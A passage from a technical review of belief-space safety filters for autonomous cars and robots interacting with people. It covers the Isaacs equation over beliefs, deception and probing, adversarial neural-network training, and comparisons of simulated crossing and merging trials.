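The left-turning car used the longest of these times as its branching time. In computing it, Bajcsy and colleagues allowed the other driver only actions with a probability of at least 0.27 given the driver's true goal. Without this limit, the driver could hide that goal by never carrying out the manoeuvre. With an even prior, the car ended on average 3.42 metres from its destination, compared with 6.88 metres for a car that guarded against both goals throughout. Its smallest gap averaged 0.55 metres, less than the cautious car's 0.73. When the prior favoured the wrong goal, the gap still averaged 0.54 metres, compared with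 −1.55 for the car that branched by rule of thumb. The standard deviations for the 0.55 and 0.73 metre averages were larger than the averages themselves, so these averages don't show that every run was safe.

Learning times also depend on the surroundings. In a simulated bookshop, the robot assumed that a person was walking to the door, and Bajcsy and colleagues computed how soon it could be 90% sure that this was wrong. It could take as little as 0.9 seconds. The time was short on the open floor near the door, because the person could walk away from the door. Where shelves left few ways to move, every path looked ambiguous, and the time rose to as much as 2.72 seconds. These are best-case times, so a real robot would probably need longer.

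Both analyses treat the robot as a passive observer. The 2019 method computes where the person could go without accounting for how the robot might move out of the way. The 2021 method reduces the robot's learning to a single time, which the planner uses regardless of how close the danger is. The robot can weigh learning against danger at every moment only if its own actions are part of the game.

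### The belief-space Isaacs equation

Hu and colleagues do this by playing the game on the information state $z = (x, b)$. The physical part changes according to the dynamics $f$. The belief changes according to a learning rule $f_L$, which turns the current belief and the latest observation $y_t$ into the next belief. In the crossing scene, $f_L$ is Bayes' rule. Together they give the joint dynamics

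$$z_{t+1} = F(z_t, u^e_t, u^o_t) = \begin{bmatrix} f(x_t, u^e_t, u^o_t) \\ f_L(b_t, y_t) \end{bmatrix}.$$

The observation $y_t$ depends on the physical state and on the person's action $u^o_t$. The person's action appears in both rows because it moves the person and, through $y_t$, affects the robot's belief. The robot's action appears only in the first row, but it can affect the belief later by changing the situation in which the robot observes the person.

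With these dynamics, the Isaacs equation becomes

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u^e}\ \min_{u^o \in\, \widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)} V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o)\big) \Big\}.$$

The value now depends on both the physical state and the belief, and the next state includes an updated belief. The inner minimum is over the inferred control bound, which the belief determines, instead of the fixed set in the physical equation. The safety margin $g(x)$ does not change, because a wrong belief matters only if it allows a collision.

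The next state has a wider bound if the person's action makes a discarded type probable again, and a narrower one if the action makes a type improbable. The value at that state reflects the new bound, so the calculation corrects both errors caused by holding the belief fixed.

The belief-space filter allows every action that the worst-case filter allows, and possibly others, if both use the same cut-off on the value. Let $V_{\text{wc}}(x)$ be the physical value function when the person may use the actions of every type. At the end of a game of finite length, both value functions equal $g(x)$. One step earlier, the belief-space minimum runs over a subset of the worst-case actions, so it cannot be lower than the worst-case minimum. Repeating this argument back to the start gives $V(x,b) \ge V_{\text{wc}}(x)$ for every belief $b$.

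The version of the equation in *Deception Game* also minimizes over bounded disturbances to the motion and bounded errors in the observations. Otherwise, a misread speed could change the belief in a way the analysis does not cover.

### Why the guarantee holds

The physical state never enters the failure set if $V(z_0) \ge 0$, the robot always takes the maximising action, and the inference hypothesis holds at every step.

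The proof is by induction, as for physical states. If $V(z_t) \ge 0$ at some step $t$, no collision is happening, and the robot's maximising action $u^e_t$ satisfies

$$V\big(F(z_t, u^e_t, u^o)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } u^o \in \widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z_t).$$

By the inference hypothesis, the person's actual action $u^o_t$ is in that set. So $V(z_{t+1}) \ge 0$, and the same argument applies at step $t+1$.

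This policy uses a single value function throughout, unlike the policy that switches between value functions. When the belief changes, the policy evaluates the same function at a new point, where the previous step has already ensured that the value is at least zero.

The proof requires the robot to update its belief by the same rule $f_L$ that the designer used to compute $V$, but the rule need not be Bayes' rule and the belief need not be correct. Even a rule that never changed the belief would satisfy this requirement. It would be useless in practice, because people would soon do things outside the bound and the inference hypothesis would fail. That hypothesis is therefore the only assumption that requires the inference to be good.

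If the person acts outside the bound once, the induction fails at that step, and $V(z_{t+1})$ may be negative. If it is still at least zero, the guarantee starts again from there. If it is negative, the person can force a collision while staying within the bound from then on, though they might not do so.

### Reaching a target and avoiding failure

The equation above is the one that Hu uses in 2026, and it only requires the robot to avoid failure. The 2023 paper uses a reach-avoid game, in which the robot must also arrive somewhere. A second margin $\ell(x)$ is at or above zero inside a target set, which in the crossing scene is the road beyond a certain line. (It is unrelated to the $\ell$ that measures learning above.) The equation becomes

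$$V(z) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max\big\{ \ell(x),\ \max_{u^e}\min_{u^o \in\, \widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)} V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o)\big)\big\} \Big\}.$$

The value is at least zero only if the robot is out of collision now and either is already in the target set or has an action that keeps the value at or above zero. In a game of fixed length, the value at the last step is $\min\{g(x), \ell(x)\}$, so the robot cannot postpone its arrival forever. A longer game gives the robot more time to arrive, so the value never decreases as the game gets longer, whereas in the avoid-only game it never increases.

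A negative value therefore has different meanings in the two papers. In the avoid-only game, it means that the person can force a collision, whereas in the reach-avoid game it may mean only that the person can keep the robot from arriving. For example, a car that has stopped safely in front of someone who could block the road indefinitely has a negative value only in the reach-avoid game.

The avoid-only form suits a filter better because the task controller handles progress, and a filter should not treat a harmless stop as a failure. The reach-avoid form suits a policy that drives the car on its own. The reach-avoid guarantee ends when the car reaches the target set, so the designer has to place that set where the encounter is over.

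### The switching rule

At run time, BeliefSF works like the switching filter for physical states. As Hu writes the rule, it lets the task controller's action $\pi^{\text{task}}(z)$ through if

$$V\big(F(z, \pi^{\text{task}}(z), u^o)\big) \ge \delta,$$

and otherwise applies the fallback. The safe-set level $\delta$ is the value that a state must reach to count as safe.

This condition contains the person's action $u^o$ in the very step that the filter is about to decide on. A simulation program can look that action up. A car on the road learns it only after it has acted itself. A sound check must therefore assume the worst action in the inferred control bound:

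$$\min_{u^o \in\, \widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)} V\big(F(z, \pi^{\text{task}}(z), u^o)\big) \ge \delta.$$

Hsu and colleagues' switching rule for physical states uses the minimum value over the person's possible actions within a bound. A filter could instead use the value for the person's predicted action, but the check would then be sound only if no other action in the bound led to a lower value.

With the minimum in place, the induction proof covers the filtered robot under any task controller. If the task controller's action passes the check, the next value is at least $\delta$ whatever the person does within the bound. If the action fails, the fallback takes over. It always has an action that keeps the value from decreasing, because the Isaacs equation ensures that $V(z)$ cannot exceed the max-min term. The value therefore never drops below $\delta$ if it starts at or above it. A $\delta$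 above 0 is useful only when the value function contains errors, since $\delta = 0$ is enough for an exact one.

### The crossing example continued

In the invented example, a car travels at 10 metres per second and must brake at least 10 metres before the crossing point to stop in time. If it continues from there, it needs 1.5 seconds to get clear. The person is 6 metres from the car's path and has twice moved towards it at 1 metre per second, so the car's belief that the person is riding a Segway is 0.12.

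In 1.5 seconds, a pedestrian can cover at most 3 metres and a rider 12. The worst-case filter brakes because it guards against the rider. With a threshold of 0.2, the belief-space filter guards only against speeds from −2 to 2 metres per second, where negative speeds are towards the car's path. Before it lets the car continue, it must also check whether this range could widen to include the rider's speeds again during those 1.5 seconds.

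In this example, an observed speed $v$ changes the log-odds of pedestrian over rider by $v+2$, which is zero or more for every speed from −2 to 2. As long as the person stays within the current bound, the belief that they are a rider never rises, so the bound never widens. The person gets no closer than 3 metres to the path, and the car may go. If the person is a rider and sets off at 8 metres per second, the inference hypothesis fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

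The belief is part of the state, so two identical traffic scenes can differ in safety. For example, when the car is just past its last stopping point, it is safe if the belief in the rider is 0.19 and unsafe if the belief is 0.21.

A small change to the model can bring the rider's speeds back into the bound. Suppose a pedestrian may also run at up to 3 metres per second, the robot observes the person every half second, and all else stays the same. A speed of −3 is now within the pedestrian's bound, but observing it lowers the log-odds by 1. If the belief in the rider starts at 0.12, this observation raises it to 0.27, which puts the rider's speeds back in the bound for the remaining second. The person can then cover 1.5 metres in the first half second and another 8 in the remaining second. Someone on a Segway might well set off like this, gathering speed over half a second.

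The contingency policy does not account for this sequence because it has excluded the rider from consideration and assumes that the person can cover at most 4.5 metres. The table compares the two for several starting beliefs.

| Belief in rider at the last stopping point | Farthest the person can get, belief-space analysis | Belief-space filter | Farthest the person can get, contingency analysis | Contingency policy |
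|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12 m | brakes | 12 m | brakes |
| 0.12 | 9.5 m | brakes | 4.5 m | continues |
| 0.05 | 7 m | brakes | 4.5 m | continues |
| 0.03 | 4.5 m | continues | 4.5 m | continues |

The car can continue only if its belief about the rider would stay below the designer's threshold of 0.2 even after two observations at −3. This requires a starting belief below about 0.033, so the car needs much stronger evidence than the threshold alone would demand. The designer does not have to work out this stricter limit by hand, because solving the game accounts for how fast the belief can change and how long the car is exposed.

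### An exactly solved test

Hu and colleagues tested all four policies in the 1,000 simplified crossings mentioned earlier, using a version of the scene small enough to solve without neural networks. The person could move only along a straight line across the road, and the car followed a simpler model. The state had five numbers: three for the car, one for the person's position and one for the belief. The team computed all four policies on grids of the same resolution, so differences in numerical accuracy do not explain the results.

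The starting positions, the robot's initial belief and the person's hidden type varied from trial to trial, and all policies were tested on the same scenarios. The threshold was 0.2, and the simulated person's controls stayed within the inferred bound.

| Policy | Trials with a failure | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable type | 11% | 4.49 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s |
| Worst case | 0% | 6.27 s |
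| Belief-space | 0% | 4.73 s |

The completion times of the most optimistic policy and the worst-case policy differ by 1.78 seconds. The belief-space policy saved 1.54 seconds of that difference, or about 87%, without a failure. By the proof, there should be no failures as long as the person keeps to the bound, so their absence mainly confirms that the grid was fine enough and the program correct. The time saved is more informative, because the theory shows only that the belief-space policy is no more restrictive than the worst-case one, not how much the two differ.

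The contingency policy did worse than the belief-space policy on both measures, although both used the same threshold. Holding the belief fixed can explain both results. The policy keeps guarding against types that the robot would soon have ruled out, which slows the robot down, and it doesn't guard against a type it has dropped if that type becomes probable again.

All four policies used the reach-avoid form of the game and drove the car without a separate task controller. The trials therefore compare the game solutions, but do not measure how often a filter based on them would override such a controller.

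## Deception by the person and probing by the robot

In the game over positions and beliefs, an action by either player can change both where everyone is and what the robot learns. Engineers call planning for both effects dual control, a term that dates to A. A. Feldbaum's work in 1960. The worst-case person acts to keep the robot unsure, while the robot acts to find out whom it is facing.

### What makes an action informative

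According to Hu and Fisac, an action has a dual control effect if it can change the robot's future uncertainty about something hidden. For a list of types, the measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the belief,

$$H(b) = -\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,\ln b(\theta),$$

which is zero when the robot is certain and largest when all types are equally probable. With two types it is 0.69 at 50/50, and 0.37 once the belief in one of them has fallen to 0.12.

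Their planner minimises an expected cost. Like the safety game, it works backwards from the end:

$$V_k(x,b) = \min_{u}\Big\{ c(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x',b')\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one step, such as lost time, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the next state and belief. Because the next value depends on $b'$, an action that leads to a more useful belief lowers the total cost. The formula contains no separate reward for information, so the best policy probes only as far as probing lowers the expected cost. Solving it exactly is possible only for the simplest problems, and Hu and Fisac approximate it with a tree of possible futures. Other planners add an explicit bonus for reducing uncertainty, which leaves the designer to decide how much information is worth. (Some dual-control planners also anticipate a safety filter's overrides, and clarity-aware control sets targets for how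 much the robot must know.)

The belief-space Isaacs equation has no bonus for probing either, but it uses the worst case instead of the average. So the robot has a reason to probe only if knowing the person's type would raise the worst-case safety margin. A car that can already pass safely in front of both a pedestrian and a Segway rider gains nothing from finding out which one is there.

In the crossing scene, the likelihood of a speed depends on the kind of road user, not on the car's position, so the car cannot get a better view by moving. It can learn faster only by getting the person to act differently. Robotics researchers call this active information gathering, a family of planning methods. It is different from active inference, a neuroscience theory that explains perception and action as ways of minimising a quantity called free energy.

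### Why the worst-case person deceives

Deception can arise from the Isaacs equation without a separate term for it, because the person picks whichever action in the inferred control bound leads to the lowest next value. That value tends to be lower if the bound still allows for a fast type, since the person then has more ways to cause a collision later. Keeping the robot unsure can therefore lower the value more than moving closer to it.

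In the invented example, each observed speed $v$ adds $v+2$ to the log-odds of pedestrian over rider, so $n$ observations with an average speed of $\bar v$ add $n(\bar v + 2)$. The person can therefore conceal their type indefinitely by moving steadily at −2 metres per second, or by alternating between −1 and −3. If they alternate and the robot starts with a 50/50 belief, the probability it assigns to rider varies between 0.27 and 0.50. Both types stay above the threshold of 0.2, so the filter has to guard against every speed from −8 to 2. The person can set off at 8 metres per second at any moment without violating the inference hypothesis.

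No pedestrian in this example can move at a speed of −3, but under the Gaussian likelihood that speed is only mild evidence for the rider. If the likelihood gave zero probability to speeds outside each type's control set, the robot would identify the rider at once. A rider would then have to keep its speed between −2 and 0 to stay ambiguous, so the designer's choice of likelihood affects how easy the robot is to deceive.

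Hiding also has a drawback for the person. An average of −2 brings them 2 metres closer to the car's path every second, so someone who starts 6 metres away reaches it after three seconds. Once they have crossed, they are out of the way.

The inference hypothesis excludes a more damaging trick, in which a rider imitates a pedestrian until the filter drops the rider type, and then dashes. The guarantee therefore covers people who keep the robot uncertain, but not those who give it a false belief and then exploit it.

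Hu trained a simulated opponent by trial and error in the crossing scene, and it learned to deceive the car with motions that kept the car's belief close to even. Hu and colleagues saw similar behaviour at an intersection where a neural network predicted the other car's path. The adversary moved in ways that shifted the predictions towards paths that intercepted the robot, and small deviations from the predicted action could quickly and dramatically change the robot's belief.

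### The left-turn trial

In one simulated run by Hu and colleagues, the person hid their type and the car probed for it. The car started with an even belief about whether the person was a pedestrian or a Segway rider. It approached for 4.4 seconds while the person alternated between pedestrian and Segway motions, then turned left. The person responded by moving up across the road, towards the side the car was now heading for, which a Segway rider in this model cannot do. This revealed that the person was a pedestrian, who could move back down at only 2 metres per second, compared with 8 for a rider. The car then turned right and passed in front of the person.

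The turn seems to have worked because it blocked the upper side, which would have been open to the car if the person had stayed put. Blocking that side required moving upward, which the control sets allow only a pedestrian to do. In the invented example, a single observation at +2 adds 4 to the log-odds and cuts the belief in the rider from 0.5 to 0.018. After that, no speed within a pedestrian's range can restore the belief in the rider, so the person cannot resume the deception without violating the inference hypothesis.

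It is harder to say how much of the turn served to gather information. Hu and colleagues describe the probing as deliberate, but the policy has no separate part for it, and a left turn is an ordinary way to drive around somebody. They chose the run as a representative example, and both players used neural networks that only approximate the best strategies. The learned policy also drove the car by itself, whereas a switching filter would take over only near the edge of the safe set, so any earlier, gentler probing would be up to the task controller.

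### Guarding against people who rarely deceive

Guarding against deception is useful even though few people crossing a road are trying to deceive the car, because the belief update uses only the observed motion. Someone who hesitates, looks at a phone or speeds up gradually can produce the same sequence of speeds as a deceiver. If the car is safe against that sequence, it is safe whatever the cause, so the designer does not need to explain why people move ambiguously.

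Hu and colleagues tested their policy with simulated people who headed for a goal with some random variation and were not trying to cause a collision. Over 1,000 crossings in the full scene, their policy failed in 0.5% of trials. The policy that assumes the person is the most probable type failed in 10.3%, the contingency policy in 6%, and the worst-case policy in 5.2%. In theory the worst-case policy should be the safest, but all four were neural approximations. Training against a deceiver evidently did not worsen the car's behaviour around people whose movements were random but not deceptive.

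Their results also show that an adversary is a demanding test only if it targets the car's belief. An adversary that ignored the belief caused failures in 5.2% of trials with the most-probable-type policy and 1.5% with the contingency policy, fewer than the noisy but harmless people did. Hu argues that a person less aggressive than the one used in testing will typically cause no more failures, but presents this as an observation from experience. This claim is more plausible when the test adversary exploits the robot's belief, since such adversaries caused the most failures for every policy in the 2023 comparison.

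The car must be more cautious early in the encounter, keeping a way out in case the person's behavior stays ambiguous. With an ordinary person, this extra caution ends once their behavior shows what type of person they are. In the exactly solved crossings, the belief-space policy took 0.24 seconds longer on average than the most optimistic policy, and guarding against deception accounts for at most part of that delay. A planner with a reliable estimate of how often people behave ambiguously could weigh the risk and sometimes go sooner. The worst-case approach makes sense when nobody has such an estimate, or when a collision is too serious to risk for the sake of saving seconds.

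### Does probing itself help?

A belief-space filter is less cautious partly because it relies on information that will arrive anyway, for example from a person standing still at the kerb. The robot can also probe, which means acting to get information that would otherwise come later or not at all.

Neither BeliefSF paper separates deception from probing. Hu reports that the belief-space filter was safe in 94.3% of 1,000 trials against an adversary, compared with 77.7% for a filter that used only physical states. It finished within ten seconds in 99.8% of trials, compared with 37.6% for the physical-state filter. The safety rates correspond to the failure rates of 5.7% and 22.3% in the 2023 paper, so they should not count as a second confirmation. The comparison is also between whole policies, so the gap could come from the narrower bound, from information the car would have received anyway,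 from probing, or from how well each network trained.

Replaying recorded people would remove the benefit of probing, because a recording cannot react to the robot. Hu and colleagues replayed one recorded driver at the intersection, but all three policies they tried got through the intersection, so the test provides little evidence about the value of probing.

Outside belief-space filters, some experiments do vary probing by itself. Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, give their planner the objective

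$$J = J_{\text{task}} + \lambda J_{\text{info}},$$

where $J_{\text{info}}$ is lower for actions whose results should say more about the unknown quantities. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives a robot that learns only from what it happens to see. In two simulated chases, the fleeing robot had to learn what its pursuer was trying to minimise, and a larger $\lambda$ reduced its estimation error. In one of them, the passive robot also learned better than a robot acting at random. Palafox and colleagues suspect that fleeing already took it to informative places. They measured the accuracy of the estimates, and their planner had no safety filter.

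*Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya and Liu, 2022) is more relevant to the question because its robot had a safety controller. A simulated person walked to a goal while a force that weakened with distance pushed them away from the robot. One version of the robot simply headed for its own goal, another sought out situations in which it was uncertain about the person, and a third avoided such situations.

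When the robot had to learn only the part of the person's motion that did not depend on the robot, all three versions learned equally well. When it had to learn how the person reacted to it, the version that sought uncertainty learned a much better model than the passive version, as measured on new starting positions. The version that avoided uncertainty fled from the person, and its predictions were accurate along its own path but poor elsewhere. In Hu and Fisac's driving example, the car likewise learns less about a driver who prefers the left lane, because its actions influence that driver less.

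Better knowledge did not always make the safety controller more permissive. Probing by seeking uncertainty gave the robot more safe options than passive learning only if the person reacted while the robot was still at a safe distance. With a weak push, the person reacted noticeably only when the robot was closer than the minimum safe distance. The safety controller kept the robot out of that zone, so probing gave it no more safe options. With a stronger push, the person reacted from further away, and probing gave the robot more room to move. These results are averages over ten simulated starting conditions.

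### Probing in traffic and in the kitchen

In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) use probing to help a car merge into traffic and cross intersections that have no traffic signals. Covariance steering means controlling both the expected state of the car and the spread around it. The car keeps a belief over three possible intents of the other driver (aggressive, neutral and cooperative) and over several ways of carrying out each one. For example, a yielding driver may slow gradually or brake suddenly.

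At each step, the planner looks for an action that should both lower the entropy of this belief and nudge the driver towards a safe response. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would reward uncertainty, but the description makes the intention clear.) The planner separately limits the average cost of the worst few simulated futures (the worst 5 of 100 with the best settings). The table gives the results of 500 simulated runs per planner in each scene.

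| Planner | Merges completed safely | Time to merge | Gap when merging | Intersections crossed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes for maximum information | 82% | 6.80 s | 9.54 m | 78% |
| Limits risk without probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 9.84 m | 84% |
| Probes using several predicted futures | 92% | 5.25 s | 8.10 m | 88% |
| Chakravarty and colleagues | 96% | 2.03 s | 7.60 m | 94% |

The planner that probed for maximum information did worse than the one that did not probe, so probing alone does not make a planner better. The best-performing method differs from the others in its belief model, probing and risk limit. No run removes only one of these, so their separate effects are unknown.

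The simulated drivers reacted to probes in a fixed, predictable way. In the merging example, the driver adjusted speed and then yielded, and the car's belief about the driver moved from aggressive to neutral to cooperative. The probe partly caused the cooperation that the car inferred. In BeliefSF, however, a type is something the person already has and the robot has to discover.

Ghose and colleagues have the robot steer people towards what they call critical decision points, states in which different goals call for different next actions. Suppose the ingredients on the table would suit either a salad or a stew. A robot that starts filling the pan may be wrong about the dish. If it instead fetches the last ingredients that both dishes need, the person has to decide whether the kale goes into the bowl or the pan, which shows the robot which dish they are making.

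Their robot looks four actions ahead and balances choosing actions that are useful for many dishes with reaching states that will reveal the person's goal. In simulated cooking with 30 recipes, it and its partner needed 0.70 steps more than the ideal average of 18.7. A robot that maximised information gain needed 7.02 extra steps, and one that acted on its current belief without trying to steer the person needed 11.0. Dropping either aim made the results worse. This is some evidence that seeking revealing states helps, although a robot that does only generally useful things also leaves the revealing steps to the person.

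They also tested the idea in a game of hide-and-seek. The seeker showed itself to make the hider flee towards a critical decision point, then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. With real wheeled robots, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. Exploring at random took 39 more steps, and simply chasing the hider took 24 more.

One of the researchers controlled the hider, following prescribed strategies, and a researcher also played the cook in the two trials with a real robot arm. No recruited participants took part. The method assumes that people make no mistakes, keep the same goal and take turns with the robot. None of these assumptions is reliable for a car at a crossing.

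### When a probe is a hazard or an imposition

Seeking information can bring a robot closer to danger. When Pandya and Liu's robot had to learn how the person reacted to it, the version that sought uncertainty triggered its safety controller 19.7 times in 100 steps, compared with 6.3 for the passive version and 0.9 for the one that avoided uncertainty. Each intervention relied on the safety controller's model of the person, which the robot was still learning.

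A probe that an exact belief-space policy chooses in a safe state cannot cause a collision as long as the inference hypothesis holds. Chakravarty and colleagues' method has no such guarantee, and in fast, dense traffic their car sometimes failed to recognise an aggressive driver, committed to the manoeuvre and crashed.

Even a safe probe can be unwelcome. The safety margin in the crossing scene accounts only for collisions and the edges of the road, so it does not penalize the car for startling a pedestrian or making them change direction. Chakravarty and colleagues say their risk limit keeps probes within what people tolerate, but the designer sets the limit, and they did not measure anyone's tolerance. Their car also merged faster, partly because it left smaller gaps and got others to yield. This behavior is easier to justify when the ambiguity endangers the other driver than when it only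 delays the car.

The car can sometimes resolve its uncertainty about the person by slowing down. In the invented example, a person who hides by moving steadily towards the car's path soon crosses it, and one who stops to wait soon looks like a pedestrian.

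## Learning the filter with neural networks

Hu and colleagues could solve the simplified crossings exactly because each state had only five numbers. The full crossing scene has 18, seven for the physical state and eleven for beliefs about the person's kind and goal. No grid can hold a value function with that many dimensions, so they trained neural networks to approximate it, using simulations in which the person tries to make the car fail.

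### Why grids run out

Each number added to the state multiplies the number of grid points. The table assumes 50 values per number and four bytes per point.

| State | Numbers | Grid points | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified crossing with belief | 5 | 3.1 × 10⁸ | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Full scene without beliefs | 7 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.1 terabytes |
| Full scene with beliefs | 18 | 3.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ terabytes |

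Engineers call this the curse of dimensionality. Even a coarser grid, with ten values per number, would have 10¹⁸ points and take up four million terabytes. Its neighbouring points on a 100-metre road would be 11 metres apart, too far to tell a collision from a near miss. Removing two of the 18 numbers, which are redundant because each set of beliefs sums to one, would still leave 1.5 × 10²⁷ points at 50 values per number.

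A neural network stores the value function in its weights, and the designer chooses how many weights it has. But its accuracy depends on its training, and nobody can check its output at every state.

### Discounting the future

Training a network directly on the Isaacs equation is hard because the equation has more than one solution. For example, any constant below the smallest possible margin satisfies it. Working backwards from $g$ on a grid still leads to the right solution, but a network starts from arbitrary values and could settle on a wrong one.

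The usual remedy is to discount the future with a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u^e}\min_{u^o\in\,\widehat{\mathcal U}^o(z)} V\big(F(z,u^e,u^o)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the avoid-only form. The term $1-\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the encounter ends now, in which case only the present margin counts. Applying the update to any two candidate value functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting point.

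However, discounting also gives less weight to a collision that is still some steps away. In the lane of cells, a car two cells from the person and moving at three cells per step will hit them even if it brakes, and the exact value is −2. The discounted value is $1 - 2\gamma - \gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this is −1.61, but at $\gamma = 0.4$ it is 0.04, so the filter would treat the state as safe even though a collision is unavoidable. Discounting can only raise the value, so its errors always make states look safer than they are, and $\gamma$ has to be close to 1.

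### Training the two players against each other

Hu and colleagues used a method called ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac introduced in 2023. It has a critic and two actors. The critic $Q(z,u^e,u^o)$ estimates the score of the encounter if the players take these two actions now. One actor chooses the robot's actions and the other chooses the person's. Training repeats the following steps:

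1. Given the information state $z$, each actor proposes an action.
2. The simulator projects the person's action onto the inferred control bound, replacing a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one. If the bound runs from −2 to 2 metres per second and the actor proposes −8, the person moves at −2.
3. The simulator moves the car and the person and computes the new margin $g'$.
4. The simulator runs the robot's own inference algorithm on the new observation to get the next belief.
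5. The program stores the result and adjusts the networks using a random sample of stored steps.

The program adjusts the critic to reduce the average squared error

$$\Big(Q(z,u^e,u^o) - (1-\gamma)\,g' - \gamma\min\big\{g',\ \bar Q(z',u^{e\prime},u^{o\prime})\big\}\Big)^2,$$

where primes mark the next step and $\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. It adjusts the robot's actor towards actions with higher $Q$ and the person's actor towards actions with lower $Q$. Both actors also get a bonus for randomness, so that they keep trying new actions.

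Because the inference runs inside the simulator, the person's actor can learn movements that keep the robot unsure. The designer needs only a program that computes how the belief changes, not equations for it. The projection in step 2 enforces the inference hypothesis, so the robot never trains against someone who violates it.

The critic's target uses the actions that the two actors choose, which may not be the best available. If the person's actor has missed a way to cause a collision, the critic's values are too high and the filter may intervene too late. If the robot's actor has missed an escape, the values are too low and the filter is too cautious.

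### Why training can go in circles

The best policy for each player depends on the other's, so the two can keep chasing each other without settling. As an invented example, suppose each actor has a single weight, $r$ for the robot and $p$ for the person, and the score is

$$J = \tfrac12 r^2 + 2rp + \tfrac12 p^2.$$

The robot adjusts $r$ to raise $J$, and the person adjusts $p$ to lower it. If the person fully adapts to each $r$, they choose $p = -2r$, which gives $J = -1.5\,r^2$, so the robot does best at $r = 0$. But if $p$ stays at zero, the robot can raise $J$ by moving away from $r = 0$.

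If the robot and the person both have a learning rate of 0.1, the weights circle around zero, and after 100 steps the circles are about four times as wide as at the start. If the person's learning rate is four times the robot's, the person keeps up with each change, and both weights shrink almost to zero.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, use this remedy and also change how the critic learns. Ordinary training adjusts the critic as if the actors would stay the same, whereas MAGICS accounts for how both actors would respond to the change. For the type of actor-critic that ISAACS uses, this makes an update about 10.5 times as expensive, or 1.8 times with an approximation. (Their printed discounted equation doesn't match their training loss, which has the form given above.)

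The three networks provably converge to an equilibrium if they start close enough to it, the person's actor learns fast enough relative to the robot's, and the critic's learning rate shrinks faster than the actors'. At an equilibrium, no small change to the robot's weights helps the robot once the person's actor has adapted. This result is only local, so the robot might still fail against a very different way of causing a collision, and convergence doesn't mean that the robot is safe. The proof also doesn't show how to find a suitable starting point.

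In a simulated pendulum game, a controller trained with MAGICS won 66.5% of its games against the MAGICS adversary, while a controller from ordinary training won 61.25%. The two controllers did almost equally well against the adversary from ordinary training. Wang and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot with 36 state variables, trained in simulation to withstand pulls of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS policy kept it standing for 25 seconds while a person tugged at it with a peak force above 120 newtons. The ISAACS policy failed at a lower peak force, but the two tests were not identical because the forces were applied by hand.

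### Acting before the last moment

A switching filter waits until the learned value says that the robot is about to leave the safe set, so even a small error in the value can make it intervene too late. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, instead use the learned value as a control barrier function. Their filter picks the action closest to the task controller's that satisfies

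$$\min_{d} Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta\big(V(x)\big),$$

where $d$ is the disturbance, such as a push, and the function $\beta$ determines how much of the value must remain after one step. With $\beta(V) = 0.9\,V$, the robot may use up at most a tenth of its remaining value per step. They prove that the exact value function always leaves at least one such action inside the largest safe set. Because the critic supplies $Q$, the filter doesn't need equations for how the robot moves.

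The minimum over $d$ would take too long to compute at every step, so another network predicts the worst disturbance for each possible action. Oh and colleagues train this network against controllers saved at different stages of several training runs, because the filter may choose actions that the final fallback policy never would.

On a simulated four-legged robot with pushes of up to 50 newtons, the barrier filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% for a switching filter and 16% for the task controller alone. The test favoured the barrier filter, since the pushes came from the same network that it uses to predict the worst disturbance. Oh and colleagues did not test the barrier filter with beliefs about a person, but late intervention affects any switching filter with a learned value function, including BeliefSF.

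### The full crossing scene

Hu and colleagues trained networks for the 18-dimensional scene and ran 1,000 random crossings for each policy and each kind of simulated person. They varied the starting state, the robot's initial belief, the person's type and the goal. Colliding or leaving the road counted as a failure, and trials timed out after ten seconds. The table shows in parentheses the share of trials that failed or timed out.

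| Simulated person | Most probable type | Contingency | Worst case | Belief-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary using the robot's belief, within the bound | 40.7% (40.7%) | 31.2% (39.5%) | 22.3% (84.6%) | 5.7% (5.9%) |
| Adversary ignoring the robot's belief | 5.2% (5.2%) | 1.5% (2.3%) | 7.4% (81.2%) | 1.0% (1.5%) |
| Noisily rational person | 10.3% (10.3%) | 6.0% (14.5%) | 5.2% (54.5%) | 0.5% (0.7%) |

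The belief-space policy had the fewest failures and the fewest incomplete trials in all three rows. It had an advantage in the first row because the adversary came from the same belief-space training, and the other policies had not been trained against it. The second row favoured the worst-case policy, whose own training had produced the adversary, but that policy still failed in 7.4% of trials, compared with 1.0% for the belief-space policy. A fourth opponent could break the bound, so the guarantee does not apply in that case.

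Hu's 2026 figures appear to restate this test, since their safety rates match the first row. The completion rates also fit if only time-outs count as incomplete. The first row's time-out rates, 0.2% for the belief-space policy and 62.3% for the worst-case one, would give completion rates of 99.8% and 37.7%, and Hu reports 99.8% and 37.6%. That would mean a run that crashed before the time limit counted as completed. The belief-space policy was both safe and complete in 94.1% of trials, and the worst-case policy in 15.4%. Hu does not say that the runs are the same, and describes a filter around a task controller, whereas the 2023 policies controlled the car directly.

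### Why the worst-case policy failed

In theory, the worst-case policy never fails from a safe start, and it never failed in the crossings that were solved exactly. Its 22.3% failure rate in the full scene must therefore come from approximation errors, unsafe starts or both.

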